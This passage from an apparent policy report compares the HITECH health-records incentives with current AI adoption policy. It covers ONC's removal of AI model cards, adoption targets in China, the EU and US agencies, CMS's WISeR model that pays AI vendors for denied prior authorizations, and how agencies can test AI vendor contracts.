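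According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters also opposed removing the model cards, but ONC kept to its proposal. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that it had seen no benefits that justified the cost. It also said that the safety of algorithms should be handled by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and under the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Tom Keane, the national coordinator, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

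Some commenters answered that clinicians had never been the cards' main readers. The committee that decides to switch on a sepsis tool needs to know how the vendor trained it, though the doctors using it do not. Because the committee might read the card only once, how often doctors open it is a poor measure of its value. The benefit is also hard to measure, because when a hospital reads a card and rejects a tool, no one can count any injuries or costs it avoided. ONC also had less than two years of experience with the cards when it decided.

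The FDA does not review many of the decision support tools inside EHRs as medical devices, so the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal check left on them. That rule covers whether a tool treats groups of patients unfairly, but not whether the tool works.

Gayed, an investment writer who recommended Oracle's stock in the same article, defends the distinction by arguing that security should remain a federal matter because buyers cannot easily verify it, while vendors should decide how to explain their own AI. But a model's training data is harder to verify than security. A hospital can hire a firm to test whether its records are encrypted, while only the vendor knows which patients' data trained its sepsis tool. The argument about small hospitals' bargaining power also applies to both security and AI disclosure. ONC's stronger argument is that the cards imposed a new cost on a limited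 group of developers, while most vendors had built the security functions long ago.

Whether the cards were worth the work depends largely on how many hospitals use each tool. Suppose a vendor spends 300 hours a year on the card for a tool that 200 hospitals use. Without the card, if each hospital's committee spent ten hours getting the same facts from the vendor, the hospitals would spend 2,000 hours in total. If only five hospitals used the tool, they would spend 50 hours, so the card would take more time than it saved. ONC could have limited the requirement to widely used tools, which would have spared small developers most of the burden.

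Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Epic has promised to keep publishing it voluntarily. Because Epic is the largest vendor, many hospitals may notice little change at first. But a voluntary card may leave out embarrassing details, and a vendor that has made no attestation is harder to sue under the False Claims Act.

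### Usability and the counting of measures

ONC argued against the safety-enhanced design criterion because the underlying practices had become widespread and hardly anyone used the documents vendors published. According to Nelson Mullins (2025), another law firm, ONC also thought market forces or other rules could handle such criteria better. Raj Ratwani's team had used the vendors' documents in 2015 to show how many vendors fell short, though practice may have improved since. Market forces may not correct these problems well, because hospital managers choose the software, doctors use it, and neither group can easily switch.

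According to Gayed, ONC's final rule kept the criterion but replaced laboratory tests of finished products with attestation. Pennic also reports that ONC kept its basic usability requirements. Vendors can now sign a statement about their design process without producing the test results that let outsiders check it. The old tests were small and made products look better than they were, but they were the main public evidence on whether a vendor had tried its product on any doctors.

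One other criterion requires software to record each action that counts toward a meaningful use measure, and another requires it to calculate the resulting percentage. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists both for removal on January 1, 2027. If ONC removes them, hospitals will still have to report percentages to CMS, so they will still want software that does the counting. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* makes a similar point about the proposed removals in general, that contracts and customers may still require a function after ONC stops certifying it.

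However, software can produce a count that is wrong. The government accused Greenway of leaving an error in place because it helped customers qualify for payment. Neither a hospital in that position nor its vendor has a reason to complain. Only CMS loses, and the certification test is one of the few times anyone checks the count on its behalf.

### The postponed changes to information blocking

ONC had also proposed narrowing two exceptions to the information-blocking rules because of "reported misuse and abuse". One covers infeasible requests, and the other covers how a vendor or hospital provides the data. The proposal would also have stated that "access" and "use" include automated processes, according to Nelson Mullins, so that a hospital could not turn away an AI system merely because no person was making the request. HHS said the changes would strengthen its ability to enforce the ban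 on information blocking.

The infeasibility exception preserves Halamka and Tripathi's objection in law. It protects hospitals that cannot share records for technical reasons, but hospitals that are unwilling to share can also claim it. A narrower exception would catch more of the unwilling hospitals and punish more of those that cannot share.

ONC left these rules unchanged. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, describes the decisions as delayed. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, thanked ONC for taking its concerns seriously and allowing more time.

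## Setting AI adoption targets

In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the public how to get AI into clinics faster. That same month, ONC, which is part of HHS, proposed dropping more than half of its certification criteria. HHS has not offered doctors bonuses for using AI, as the HITECH Act did for electronic health records. But governments in China, Europe and the United States have set goals for AI use or are paying for some of it. Like Congress and CMS before them, they must decide what to count and what qualifies as use.

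| Program | What it counts | Whom it pays or presses | Result for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's "AI Plus" order, 2025 | "Penetration rate" of AI devices and agents: over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Presses provinces and ministries | No measure |
| EU Digital Decade law, 2022 | Firms using cloud computing, big data or AI: 75% by 2030 | Presses member states | No measure for this target |
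| White House budget office memoranda, 2025 | No percentage; agencies must have AI officers, boards and strategies | Presses federal agencies | Risk checks on high-impact systems |
| Pentagon orders, 2025 and 2026 | People who have used its chatbot site; days from a model's release to its deployment | Presses commanders and staff | None in the headline figures |
| US rural health fund, 2025 | Whatever each state proposes | Pays states | Depends on the state |
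| HHS request on clinical AI, 2025 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Asks how to evaluate tools |

### China's undefined rate

China has the most ambitious targets. Its cabinet, the State Council, wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The order, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), does not define the rate. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, notes that there is no guidance on how officials will measure it.

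The devices include AI-powered phones and computers, connected cars, robots and wearables. Suppose 800 of a town's 1,000 adults own a phone with a built-in AI assistant, 300 have tried the assistant, and 100 use it every week. The penetration rate is 80, 30 or 10 percent, depending on the definition. An official reporting progress would rather report 80 percent, and the town can reach that figure just by waiting for people to replace their old phones.

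The State Council addressed the order to provincial governments and ministries and put the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, in charge of coordinating them. It promised government funding and purchasing but no set payment per user. It asked for "tangible results" but included no measure of whether workers, pupils or patients are better off. A later plan for manufacturing, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, has goals that are easier to check, such as selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", but officials could select them without finding out whether AI had helped any of them.

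A vague target keeps vendors from designing products just to pass a test, and it lets a farming province pursue the goal differently from an industrial one. But Beijing will learn little from the results if every province can pick a definition it already meets.

### One or more of three technologies

The European Union's *Decision (EU) 2022/2481* (2022) sets a legal target for at least 75 percent of firms to take up one or more of cloud computing, big data and AI by 2030. A firm that rents accounting software online could therefore count the same as one that runs a factory with AI.

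People often compare AI use alone with the 75 percent target. The Digital Decade Board (2026), a group of national officials who advise the European Commission, did so when it described AI uptake of 19.9 percent as lagging. The World Economic Forum (2024) made the same comparison and added that, at current rates, 17 percent of European companies would use AI by 2030. The share had already reached 20.0 percent in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021, according to the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026).

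The EU may be much closer to its target when measured as the law is worded, by the share of firms that use at least one of cloud computing, data analytics or AI. The European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026) reports that 46.7 percent of firms use cloud computing, 39.9 percent use data analytics and nearly 20 percent use AI. If every firm with data analytics or AI also uses the cloud, the share is 46.7 percent. If firms took up each technology independently, it would be about 74 percent, almost the target. The real figure is probably somewhere between, because a firm that uses one of these technologies is more likely to use another.

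The AI figure has its own weakness because it counts any firm that uses at least one AI technology, according to the European Data Portal's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The survey covers firms with ten or more employees, and the most common use is analyzing written language, at 11.8 percent of firms, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. A large company where one department analyzes customer emails with AI therefore counts the same as one that has reorganized its work around AI.

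The EU counts a firm as an AI user if it uses AI for anything, so the share can be high even if every use is rare. If there were ten possible uses, each found in 2 percent of firms independently of the others, 18 percent of firms would count as AI users. The 9 percent hospital baseline had the opposite problem, because it left out any hospital that lacked even one function.

The EU figures are probably more reliable than meaningful use reports, because firms aren't paid for saying yes in a statistical survey. Governments face the pressure instead. Member states submit national plans, the Commission makes recommendations every year, and a state that strays far from its projected path can end up in a "structured dialogue" with the Commission. That pressure may grow, because the Commission has proposed that projects funded under national plans in the next EU budget should help carry out its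 recommendations. National governments would then have more reason to prefer definitions that make them look good.

In June 2026 the Digital Decade Board recommended that the EU focus on usability and actual use, "rather than solely on whether systems have been implemented", and suggested an indicator for AI in health care. The Commission acknowledges a similar limitation in its 5G target, which measures where people can get a signal, regardless of how well the network performs. The law required a review of the targets by the end of June 2026, but the Commission's June report put the review later in the year, so officials can still change what the targets measure.

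The EU also wants all citizens to have online access to their health records by 2030, and the Board proposed measuring how much people use them. It added that any indicator of use should reflect how mature the system is, not differences in how people behave. American hospitals had wanted a similar distinction when CMS tied their payments to whether 5 percent of patients viewed their own records.

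### Orders to American agencies

Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies to expand their use of AI but set no percentage target in his memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Each agency has to appoint a chief AI officer, create a governance board, write an AI strategy and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, according to the Digital Government Hub's page on the memorandum. OMB issued a separate memorandum on buying AI at the same time. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed a "widening gap" in adoption on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing (White House, 2025).

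An agency that has an officer, a board and a strategy has met these requirements even if its staff get no benefit from AI. But the requirements also avoid a usage quota, which employees could meet with pointless queries. The risk checks come closest to measuring results, but they apply only to high-impact systems, so they would not cover a writing assistant that wastes its users' time. The structure has lasted through changes of president, perhaps because agencies have to count so little. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traces agency inventories of AI systems back to the first Trump administration.

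The Pentagon pressed individuals much harder. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a site where its roughly three million military, civilian and contract personnel can use commercial chatbots, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to make it part of their daily work. Within about two months the department reported more than a million unique users. That figure includes anyone who logged in once, perhaps out of curiosity or because a superior asked.

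In January 2026 Hegseth also ordered the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Compliance with such a deadline is easy to check and hard to fake, and the deadline addresses a real problem, since a model can become outdated before the military approves it. But a 30-day limit could also cut testing short, as HITECH's early start date did.

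### Technology money for rural health

The Rural Health Transformation Program is the most similar of the six to HITECH, because it provides federal money for health care through CMS. Congress created the program in July 2025 and gave it $50 billion to distribute to states over five years. States can use the money for several purposes, including helping rural providers adopt remote monitoring, robotics and AI. The law doesn't reserve a fixed share for technology.

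Each state proposed its own projects and measures, so one might count clinics that have an AI scribe while another tracks how many diabetic patients have their blood sugar under control. This makes national totals hard to calculate, but it also allows comparisons that HITECH ruled out by giving every doctor the same list of requirements. If two states bought similar tools and only one saw patients improve, CMS could investigate why.

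The program has a deadline like HITECH's. A state that doesn't spend a year's money by the end of the following fiscal year loses it, and a state health department facing that deadline may buy whatever a vendor can deliver by September. CMS seems to have learned from HITECH in one respect, because it allows states to spend no more than 5 percent of their award on replacing EHRs that already had HITECH certification. The cap limits how much the federal government spends on the same software twice, but it also leaves some rural clinics with the poor products they bought in 2012.

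### What HHS asked and how hospitals replied

In a request for comments in the Federal Register (2025), HHS asked how it could use regulation, payment and research funding to speed the adoption of AI in clinical care. Its ten specific questions included which payment changes would encourage effective use, how to evaluate tools before and after installation, where AI had fallen short, and what worried patients. HHS also conceded that its payment policies often have "unintended consequences" and that covering new inventions rarely reduces net spending.

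HHS asked these questions before writing a payment schedule, whereas in 2009 Congress set the payments for electronic health records before the agencies had defined meaningful use. But the department had already decided to move faster on AI. The "one big question" in ASTP/ONC's *HHS Wants Your Ideas to Accelerate AI in Clinical Care* was what it would look like to use the whole department to accelerate AI. None of the ten questions is about which uses of AI the government should leave alone or slow down.

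The Federal Register page lists 7,330 comments, while Sheppard Mullin's *HHS Asks the Public*, a law firm's summary, puts the number at nearly 500.

Hospitals asked for money, as they had in 2008, and the American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026) attributed many hospitals' inability to invest in AI to inadequate payment. The association wanted Medicare's rates to cover the time clinicians spend checking AI output, as well as maintenance, data storage and insurance against cyberattacks. Paying for checking is a good idea, because HITECH's payments did not depend on how much time the software took, and doctors absorbed the extra work. If a tool saves a radiologist four minutes on a scan but she needs three to check its findings, she saves only one minute, and a hospital that budgets for four will overload her.

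The association also insisted that payment for AI should not come at the expense of other services. Medicare often has to offset higher rates for one service by cutting rates for others, so a bonus for using AI could lower the pay of a doctor who doesn't use it. HITECH paid its bonuses with new money and imposed its penalties years later.

The association asked for voluntary certification based on industry standards, because hospitals can't keep track of all the new vendors. It also wanted standards for checking tools after installation, with vendors responsible for keeping the tools accurate. EHR certification was technically voluntary too, but Medicare payments made it compulsory in practice, and the same would happen with AI certification if Medicare tied money to it.

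Smaller providers are less ready. The hospital association reported that 74 percent of hospitals have multiple teams responsible for evaluating predictive AI. In a January 2026 poll of 328 medical group leaders, only 20 percent had AI governance structures or formal policies in place, and 56 percent had none in place or in development, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026). Many rural hospitals have not deployed AI at all because they lack the staff to oversee it. A bonus might lead these providers to adopt AI quickly, even if they have no one to notice when a tool goes wrong.

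In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the AI model cards in a rule meant to encourage innovation. The medical groups' association also asked HHS to keep some form of the cards, arguing that buyers need this kind of information to adopt AI safely. The hospital association cited the cards as an existing safeguard that HHS should build on.

The Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents nonprofit insurers, wanted payment tied to measurable improvements in quality, access and total cost. It also wanted to prevent the government from later reclaiming money from providers who use AI in good faith. Similar protection under HITECH might have let doctors keep their bonuses whether they had lost the record of a security assessment or never done one. Heart specialists warned about tools that produce too many alerts or require a second set of notes, both familiar complaints about EHRs.

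The hospital association's main example of AI falling short was insurers' use of it to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The association says this has led to more wrongful denials, which doctors then spend time appealing. It cites a study in which more than 80 percent of appealed denials by private Medicare plans were overturned, and a survey in which 62 percent of doctors thought insurers' AI was increasing denials of necessary care. The overturned appeals do not show that AI caused the denials, since insurers were refusing care long before they used it, and hospitals have a financial interest in the dispute. But a national count of AI adoption would treat an insurer's denial tool the same as a hospital's scan reader.

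### Users, minutes and productivity

Governments that want to measure more than the number of users often ask users how much time they save. In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts and summarizes text inside office software. The UK's Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Users estimated the savings themselves, and people new to a tool may not remember how long the work used to take.

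The Department for Business and Trade was more cautious in its own 2025 evaluation, which covered 1,000 Copilot licenses over the same months. About two-thirds of users used Copilot at least once a week, and 30 percent used it at least once a day. The department could have reported either figure as its adoption rate. The average user took little more than one recorded action per working day. If the larger trial's users were similar, each action would have had to save more than 20 minutes to produce that trial's 26-minute average, which is possible for summarizing a long meeting but not for polishing an email.

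The department's evaluators also observed people doing set tasks with and without Copilot. Those with Copilot summarized reports faster and better. They produced slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analyzed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. Most users were satisfied with Copilot, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though they had collected little data on that question.

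The UCSF doctors also reported relief after the billing rules changed, though their logs showed little difference in time spent. In both cases the tool or rule may have made work more pleasant, which has some value. But a finance ministry would be making a mistake if it multiplied 26 minutes by the size of the civil service and cut the staff budget to match.

Usage figures become even less reliable when someone's job depends on them, as Goodhart's law predicts. Suppose an agency wants 80 percent of its staff to use an AI assistant every week, and managers receive a list of those who haven't. An employee with no use for the tool can ask it to reword an email she has already finished, and she then counts the same as a colleague who used it to find an error in a contract. If the agency counts the volume of text instead, she can have an AI agent summarize old files all night.

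Hospitals that created dead letter boxes had to set up an address and send something to it, but an AI agent can generate fake use by itself. A vendor that charges by volume earns more from that fake use.

Usage figures can also be too low. More than a third of EU workers use AI at work, but only a fifth of firms say they use it. Part of the gap exists because large firms use AI more and employ more people. Some of it may come from workers using their own chatbot accounts without telling their employers. An official who saw only the survey of firms might subsidize adoption that had already happened and miss the more urgent problem of workers putting confidential documents into personal accounts.

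### Where the HITECH comparison holds

Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu?*, name three differences between the periods of electronic health record adoption and AI adoption: the laws and regulations have changed, health workers have less capacity for new work, and the technology changes faster.

The change in law weakens the comparison with HITECH, because no statute pays American doctors to adopt AI or makes them buy a certified product. HITECH's record is more worrying now that the workforce is tired, since a hospital already short of nurses would find it harder to get through the slow first year with a new system.

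The faster pace of change strengthens the economists' argument for waiting, since a tool chosen to meet a 2027 deadline may be obsolete by 2028. A detailed list of required functions would also go out of date quickly. But a practice can cancel a subscription to an AI scribe much more easily than a hospital can replace a $10 million EHR. Lock-in is a bigger danger when the AI comes as part of the EHR, because the hospital can't replace one without replacing the other.

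Poon and colleagues also offer five lessons, such as establishing strong governance and preparing the workforce. These lessons are for organizations that deploy AI, so they are more useful to a hospital than to a government choosing a target.

The biggest difference between AI and EHRs is that many people adopt AI without a subsidy. Fifty-nine percent of Europeans use AI tools in their personal lives. Private investors have put more than $30 billion into health care AI companies in three years, close to what the government paid in HITECH incentives, but the investors' money went to sellers rather than buyers. Doctors were less eager to buy EHRs, though adoption was rising before 2009.

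The case for subsidizing EHRs was that buyers paid while others collected the savings. For AI, it depends on the tool:

- An AI scribe mostly benefits the practice that buys it, since its doctors spend less time on notes and may see more patients. If eight in ten practices would buy one anyway, a $1,000 subsidy that persuades the other two costs $5,000 for each extra buyer.
- A tool that spots early signs of disease may save money mainly for the patient's insurer, while the hospital pays to install and check it. This is the old EHR problem, and a subsidy could help.
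- An insurer's denial tool may save the insurer money while doctors and patients bear the cost of its mistakes. The market could adopt too much of it, and a target for AI use would make that worse.

A single adoption percentage combines all three. HITECH's measures were crude, but they were at least tied to particular tasks, such as ordering drugs by computer. A government that wants more early detection would do better to set a target for early detection than for AI adoption.

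The HITECH record is therefore most relevant to the rural health fund, which combines public money, a spending deadline and buyers with few technical staff. It would also apply to the HHS effort if Medicare paid extra for using AI, and the hospitals' request for higher rates points in that direction. The certification cases would then be relevant too, because vendors would have a reason to design products to meet the payment rule.

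The Pentagon and the civilian agencies can learn most from the experience of clinicians whose hospitals chose the software for them. Staff who have to use a tool they didn't pick are the people most likely to know whether it works, and agencies can't find out what those staff know by counting logins or completing a strategy. HITECH's evidence on bonuses is of little use here, since nobody is paying these employees to adopt anything.

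China's provinces could repeat the trouble with self-reported figures, particularly if Beijing starts to reward them for a high penetration rate. The EU has the least to learn from HITECH about payments, because its target comes with no payments to firms, but the hospital baseline is a good warning about changing definitions partway through. If the review replaces "one or more of three technologies" with a measure of AI alone, the Commission will need to recalculate the earlier years before it announces a trend. HITECH offers almost no lessons about the millions of people who started using chatbots on their own, since no government set them a target.

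## Paying and auditing AI vendors

Under the HITECH Act, CMS paid doctors, who paid vendors for software that a certification body had already tested. CMS now pays some AI vendors directly, based on how much Medicare spending they prevent, under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The model began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it through 2031.

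WISeR covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as electrical nerve stimulators, epidural steroid injections and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. One vendor handles each state. A doctor can ask the vendor to approve a treatment in advance (prior authorization), or treat the patient immediately and have the vendor review the claim before Medicare pays it.

### What a denial is worth

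CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes how a vendor earns money when it denies a request for prior authorization:

payment = (regional benchmark − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount that Medicare recently paid in that area for a visit that included the service, excluding the patient's share. CMS uses an average because nobody knows what a doctor would have billed for a treatment that never happened. The discount removes savings that Medicare's regional claims contractors were already making. The payment rate can be as high as 20 percent, according to a statement from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, quoted in Courthouse News. The quality multiplier depends on how accurate and prompt the vendor is.

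Suppose the benchmark for a nerve stimulator is $10,000, the discount is $1,000 and the rate is 20 percent. A vendor with a good quality score earns $1,800 for denying the request and nothing for approving it. According to a CMS reporting guide that EFF obtained by suing the agency, a low quality score cuts payments by only 5 to 10 percent, so a vendor with a low score would still earn at least $1,620 for the denial.

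CMS pays the vendor only for denying a first request. The vendor loses the payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins, or if Medicare later pays the claim on appeal. The vendor also pays to review every resubmission. Its income from a wrongful denial therefore depends on how often doctors contest it. If 60 percent of wrongly denied doctors resubmit and win, and each new review costs the vendor $100, the average wrongful denial earns the vendor $660 (40 percent of the $1,800 payment, minus 60 percent of $100), while a correct approval earns it nothing.

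If a doctor takes more than 120 days to resubmit a denied request, it counts as a new request, so the vendor apparently keeps its payment for the old denial. Appeals apply only to claims, and a claim exists only after the patient has had the treatment. The patient must therefore go ahead with treatment after a written warning that Medicare may not pay. Patients who can't risk the bill will probably go without, and their denials will never be appealed.

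Doctors who submit at least ten requests can earn an exemption from WISeR if the vendor approves at least 90 percent of them. The vendor earns nothing from exempt doctors. If it wrongly denies two of a doctor's ten requests, that doctor stays in the program. Vendors may set a lower threshold, but they have little financial reason to.

### Why CMS pays this way

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) presents paying vendors a share of savings as an alternative to ordinary purchasing. A WISeR vendor that prevents no spending gets nothing, whereas in an ordinary purchase the government pays for the software whether or not it does any good, as it did with HITECH's $38 billion in incentives.

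CMS also had evidence that prior authorization reduces spending. After it began requiring prior authorization for certain outpatient procedures, half-yearly spending on five of them, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, fell from $51 million in 2019 to $35 million in 2023. An evaluation of a similar program for routine ambulance rides found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. The potential savings are considerable, since Medicare's advisers estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022.

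But these results do not test WISeR's payment design. Medicare pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they gained nothing from a denial in the earlier programs. Kevin Mehta, a health technology consultant quoted by Think Global Health, called WISeR's design "structurally biased".

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that strongly rewarding vendors for averted spending, which is easy to count, will draw effort away from correct decisions about patients, which are hard to judge. A flat fee per review would remove the profit from wrongful denials, but also the vendor's reason to look hard for waste. Doctors are biased toward providing more care because Medicare pays them for each service. CMS seems to have decided that a reviewer with the opposite incentive would balance this, an arrangement in which patients have no say.

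### CMS's defense

CMS answers that vendors cannot profit from wrongful denials for long. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that a human clinician must review every denial and that the program does not change what Medicare covers. The program excludes emergency care and services where a delay would put patients at substantial risk. The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* adds that CMS audits decisions, pays a vendor only once per patient for a given service, and can withhold payments or remove a vendor from the program.

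The audits could deter wrongful denials. If a vendor earns $10 million in a quarter, a 10 percent cut costs it $1 million, as much as it would make from about 1,500 wrongful denials at $660 each. But once its score has fallen to the bottom, further wrongful denials don't reduce the multiplier. After that, CMS has to rely on withholding payments or ending the contract, and ending it would leave a state without a reviewer.

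Human review is the most important safeguard, and its effectiveness depends on how carefully the reviewers work. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) summarizes EFF's doubts about whether reviewers have enough time and authority to overrule the software. A clinician who must review 240 denials in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, including time to read the patient's notes and test results. Under that pressure, most people would tend to accept the software's recommendation.

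### The approval figures from Texas

The best evidence on human review comes from Texas, where Cohere Health is the vendor. According to Nonalgorithmic, citing a report in Tech Times, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84 percent.

The AI did not approve 38 of every 100 requests. Clinicians approved 22 of those 38, or about 58 percent, and the other 16 remained denied. If Medicare had let the AI decide alone, more than twice as many requests would have been denied.

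These figures support CMS on one point, because the reviewers did not just accept the software's output. At $1,800 per denial, the 22 approvals would have cost the reviewers' employer up to $39,600 in payments.

But 58 percent isn't necessarily the AI's error rate. A vendor may design its AI to approve only the clearest cases and pass the rest to a person, and CMS has said it wants automatic approvals wherever possible. In that case the AI made no mistake on the 38 requests, because it never decided them. If the AI instead recommended denying them, it was wrong more often than right. Finding out which happened requires seeing what the software showed the reviewer about each request.

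The figures also don't show whether the 16 remaining denials were correct. Virtix Health, the Washington vendor, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to records that EFF published. Washington doctors may request more dubious treatments than Texas doctors or submit worse paperwork, but a gap that size is a good reason to have independent clinicians decide a sample of the same cases again. Checking about 400 randomly chosen denials from each state would estimate each state's error rate to within five percentage points.

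### Four warnings in three months

EFF released two batches of records, in September and October 2026. The October batch, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, put at more than 800 pages, included letters from CMS to four of the six vendors. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes the letters, which date from February and March, and the replies:

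| Vendor and state | CMS's complaint | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days; the limit was three days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no letters with prior authorization decisions | Said it joined a month late, the problems were technical, and it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
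| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denials that raised questions | None in the records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal, due on January 5, was still not working after an extension to February 5 | None in the records |

Most of these complaints concern lateness, missing letters and a missing website, which CMS could detect without judging any medical decision. Only the letter to Virtix questioned the denials themselves. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan, but that was for missing the 72-hour deadline, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

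CMS launched WISeR six months after announcing it, and the short timeline had much the same effect as HITECH's early start date. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Innovaccer blamed changing requirements and CMS's refusal to postpone. Some features were still unfinished in April.

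Here the payment design gave taxpayers some protection, since a vendor that approves everything earns nothing, but it did not protect patients from delay. On a feedback form in March, one Ohio doctor reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that Medicare issues with each decision. Another reported watching three patients cry while they waited for approval of a spinal procedure. One status report mentions a request that went unanswered for 83 days.

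In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. The state hospital association ran the survey, and a senator critical of the program published it, so the hospitals had reasons to stress the worst cases. Hanson points out that the CMS letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. But the delays are well documented in CMS's own status reports.

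The letters also show that CMS noticed the New Jersey backlog within about a month and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. CMS did not announce the warnings, and the public learned of them only because EFF sued. A New Jersey doctor waiting for a decision in February could not tell whether the delay came from a vendor backlog or a problem with her own request. WISeR is less open in this respect than EHR certification was, because ONC published the vendors' usability reports.

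The GAO concluded in May that CMS had effectively transferred authority over some Medicare payment decisions to the vendors, and should have submitted the program to Congress before it took effect. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal. A bill that would cut off WISeR's funding passed a House committee and then stalled, but lawmakers could revive it when the current spending law runs out on December 11. CMS has said it may add services, and a planning document from June 2025 lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possibilities. An 83-day wait for any of those would be far more dangerous than one for a nerve stimulator.

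### Promises and tests in federal contracts

Most agencies buy AI for an ordinary fee, so their vendors don't profit from a particular decision. These agencies rely on their contracts for protection, and some contract terms are much easier to verify than others.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, tells agencies to prevent vendors from training publicly available AI on an agency's private data without its consent, to avoid getting locked in to one supplier, and to monitor how well systems perform. A second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires contracts for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to demand truthful and ideologically neutral answers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which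 negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed a standard clause that would ban training on government data and require vendors to report incidents within 72 hours.

| Contract term | What the vendor can simply state | How an agency could test it |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the agency's private data | That it doesn't do so | Put invented facts in some files and see whether later public models repeat them |
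| Agency can move to another supplier | That its data is portable | Export the data and load it into a competitor's product |
| Vendor gives notice of new AI features | That it will | Ask the same private questions every week and look for sudden changes |
| Vendor reports incidents | That there were none | Compare its reports with the agency's own access logs |
| System performs well | Its scores on public tests | Run it on the agency's own cases |
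| Answers are truthful and neutral | Its policies and a model card | Ask matching questions that lean in opposite directions |

The ban on training is the hardest term to test. Planted facts would expose a careless vendor but not one that filtered them out or trained only on summaries. The agency mostly has to take the vendor's word, as CMS did when doctors attested to meaningful use. The vendor still has some reason to keep its promise, because knowingly lying to get paid risks a False Claims Act suit, and its own engineers can report the lie.

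An agency can test data portability in an afternoon and should do so before signing a contract. No one found the fault in eClinicalWorks's export function until someone tried it.

The budget office's minimum neutrality requirements for vendors are mainly documents, such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, along with a way for users to send complaints. It issued these requirements the same month ONC proposed to stop requiring model cards for hospital software. Documents are a sensible minimum for a cheap writing assistant, but they reveal little about how a chatbot will answer a veteran's question about benefits. An agency with thousands of such questions on file could easily test that.

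### Software that changes after approval

A tester needs to check an EHR's code for a drug only once, because the software will produce the same code every time until someone changes it. An AI scribe that writes an accurate note for one patient may invent a symptom for the next, so a tester has to estimate how often it makes mistakes. A tester who finds no serious errors in 300 notes can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 1 percent. At a 1 percent error rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day could get a note with a serious error about once a week.

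EHRs also changed after certification, but AI vendors can replace the underlying model much more often, sometimes without the customer noticing. Small changes to the vendor's instructions to the model can also alter its answers on unrelated questions. After either change, the approval covers a version that is no longer in use.

An agency can retest each new version of a vendor's AI, but this takes work. Suppose a claims reviewer's AI gets 95 percent of cases right, and the agency wants an 80 percent chance of noticing if a new version drops to 90 percent. It needs about 430 fresh cases for each version. If a clinician spends 15 minutes deciding the correct answer to each one, every retest takes about 108 hours of clinician time. That could be worthwhile for a system that denies medical care, but perhaps not for one that drafts emails. The agency could save time by asking vendors to hold back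 changes and release them together a few times a year, but it would then wait longer for improvements and fixes.

### Tuning to a public leaderboard

Fresh test cases matter because a vendor that knows the test can prepare for it, as eClinicalWorks did with its 16 drug codes. AI vendors can do this in subtler ways, some of which came to light in a 2025 dispute over the most popular chatbot ranking.

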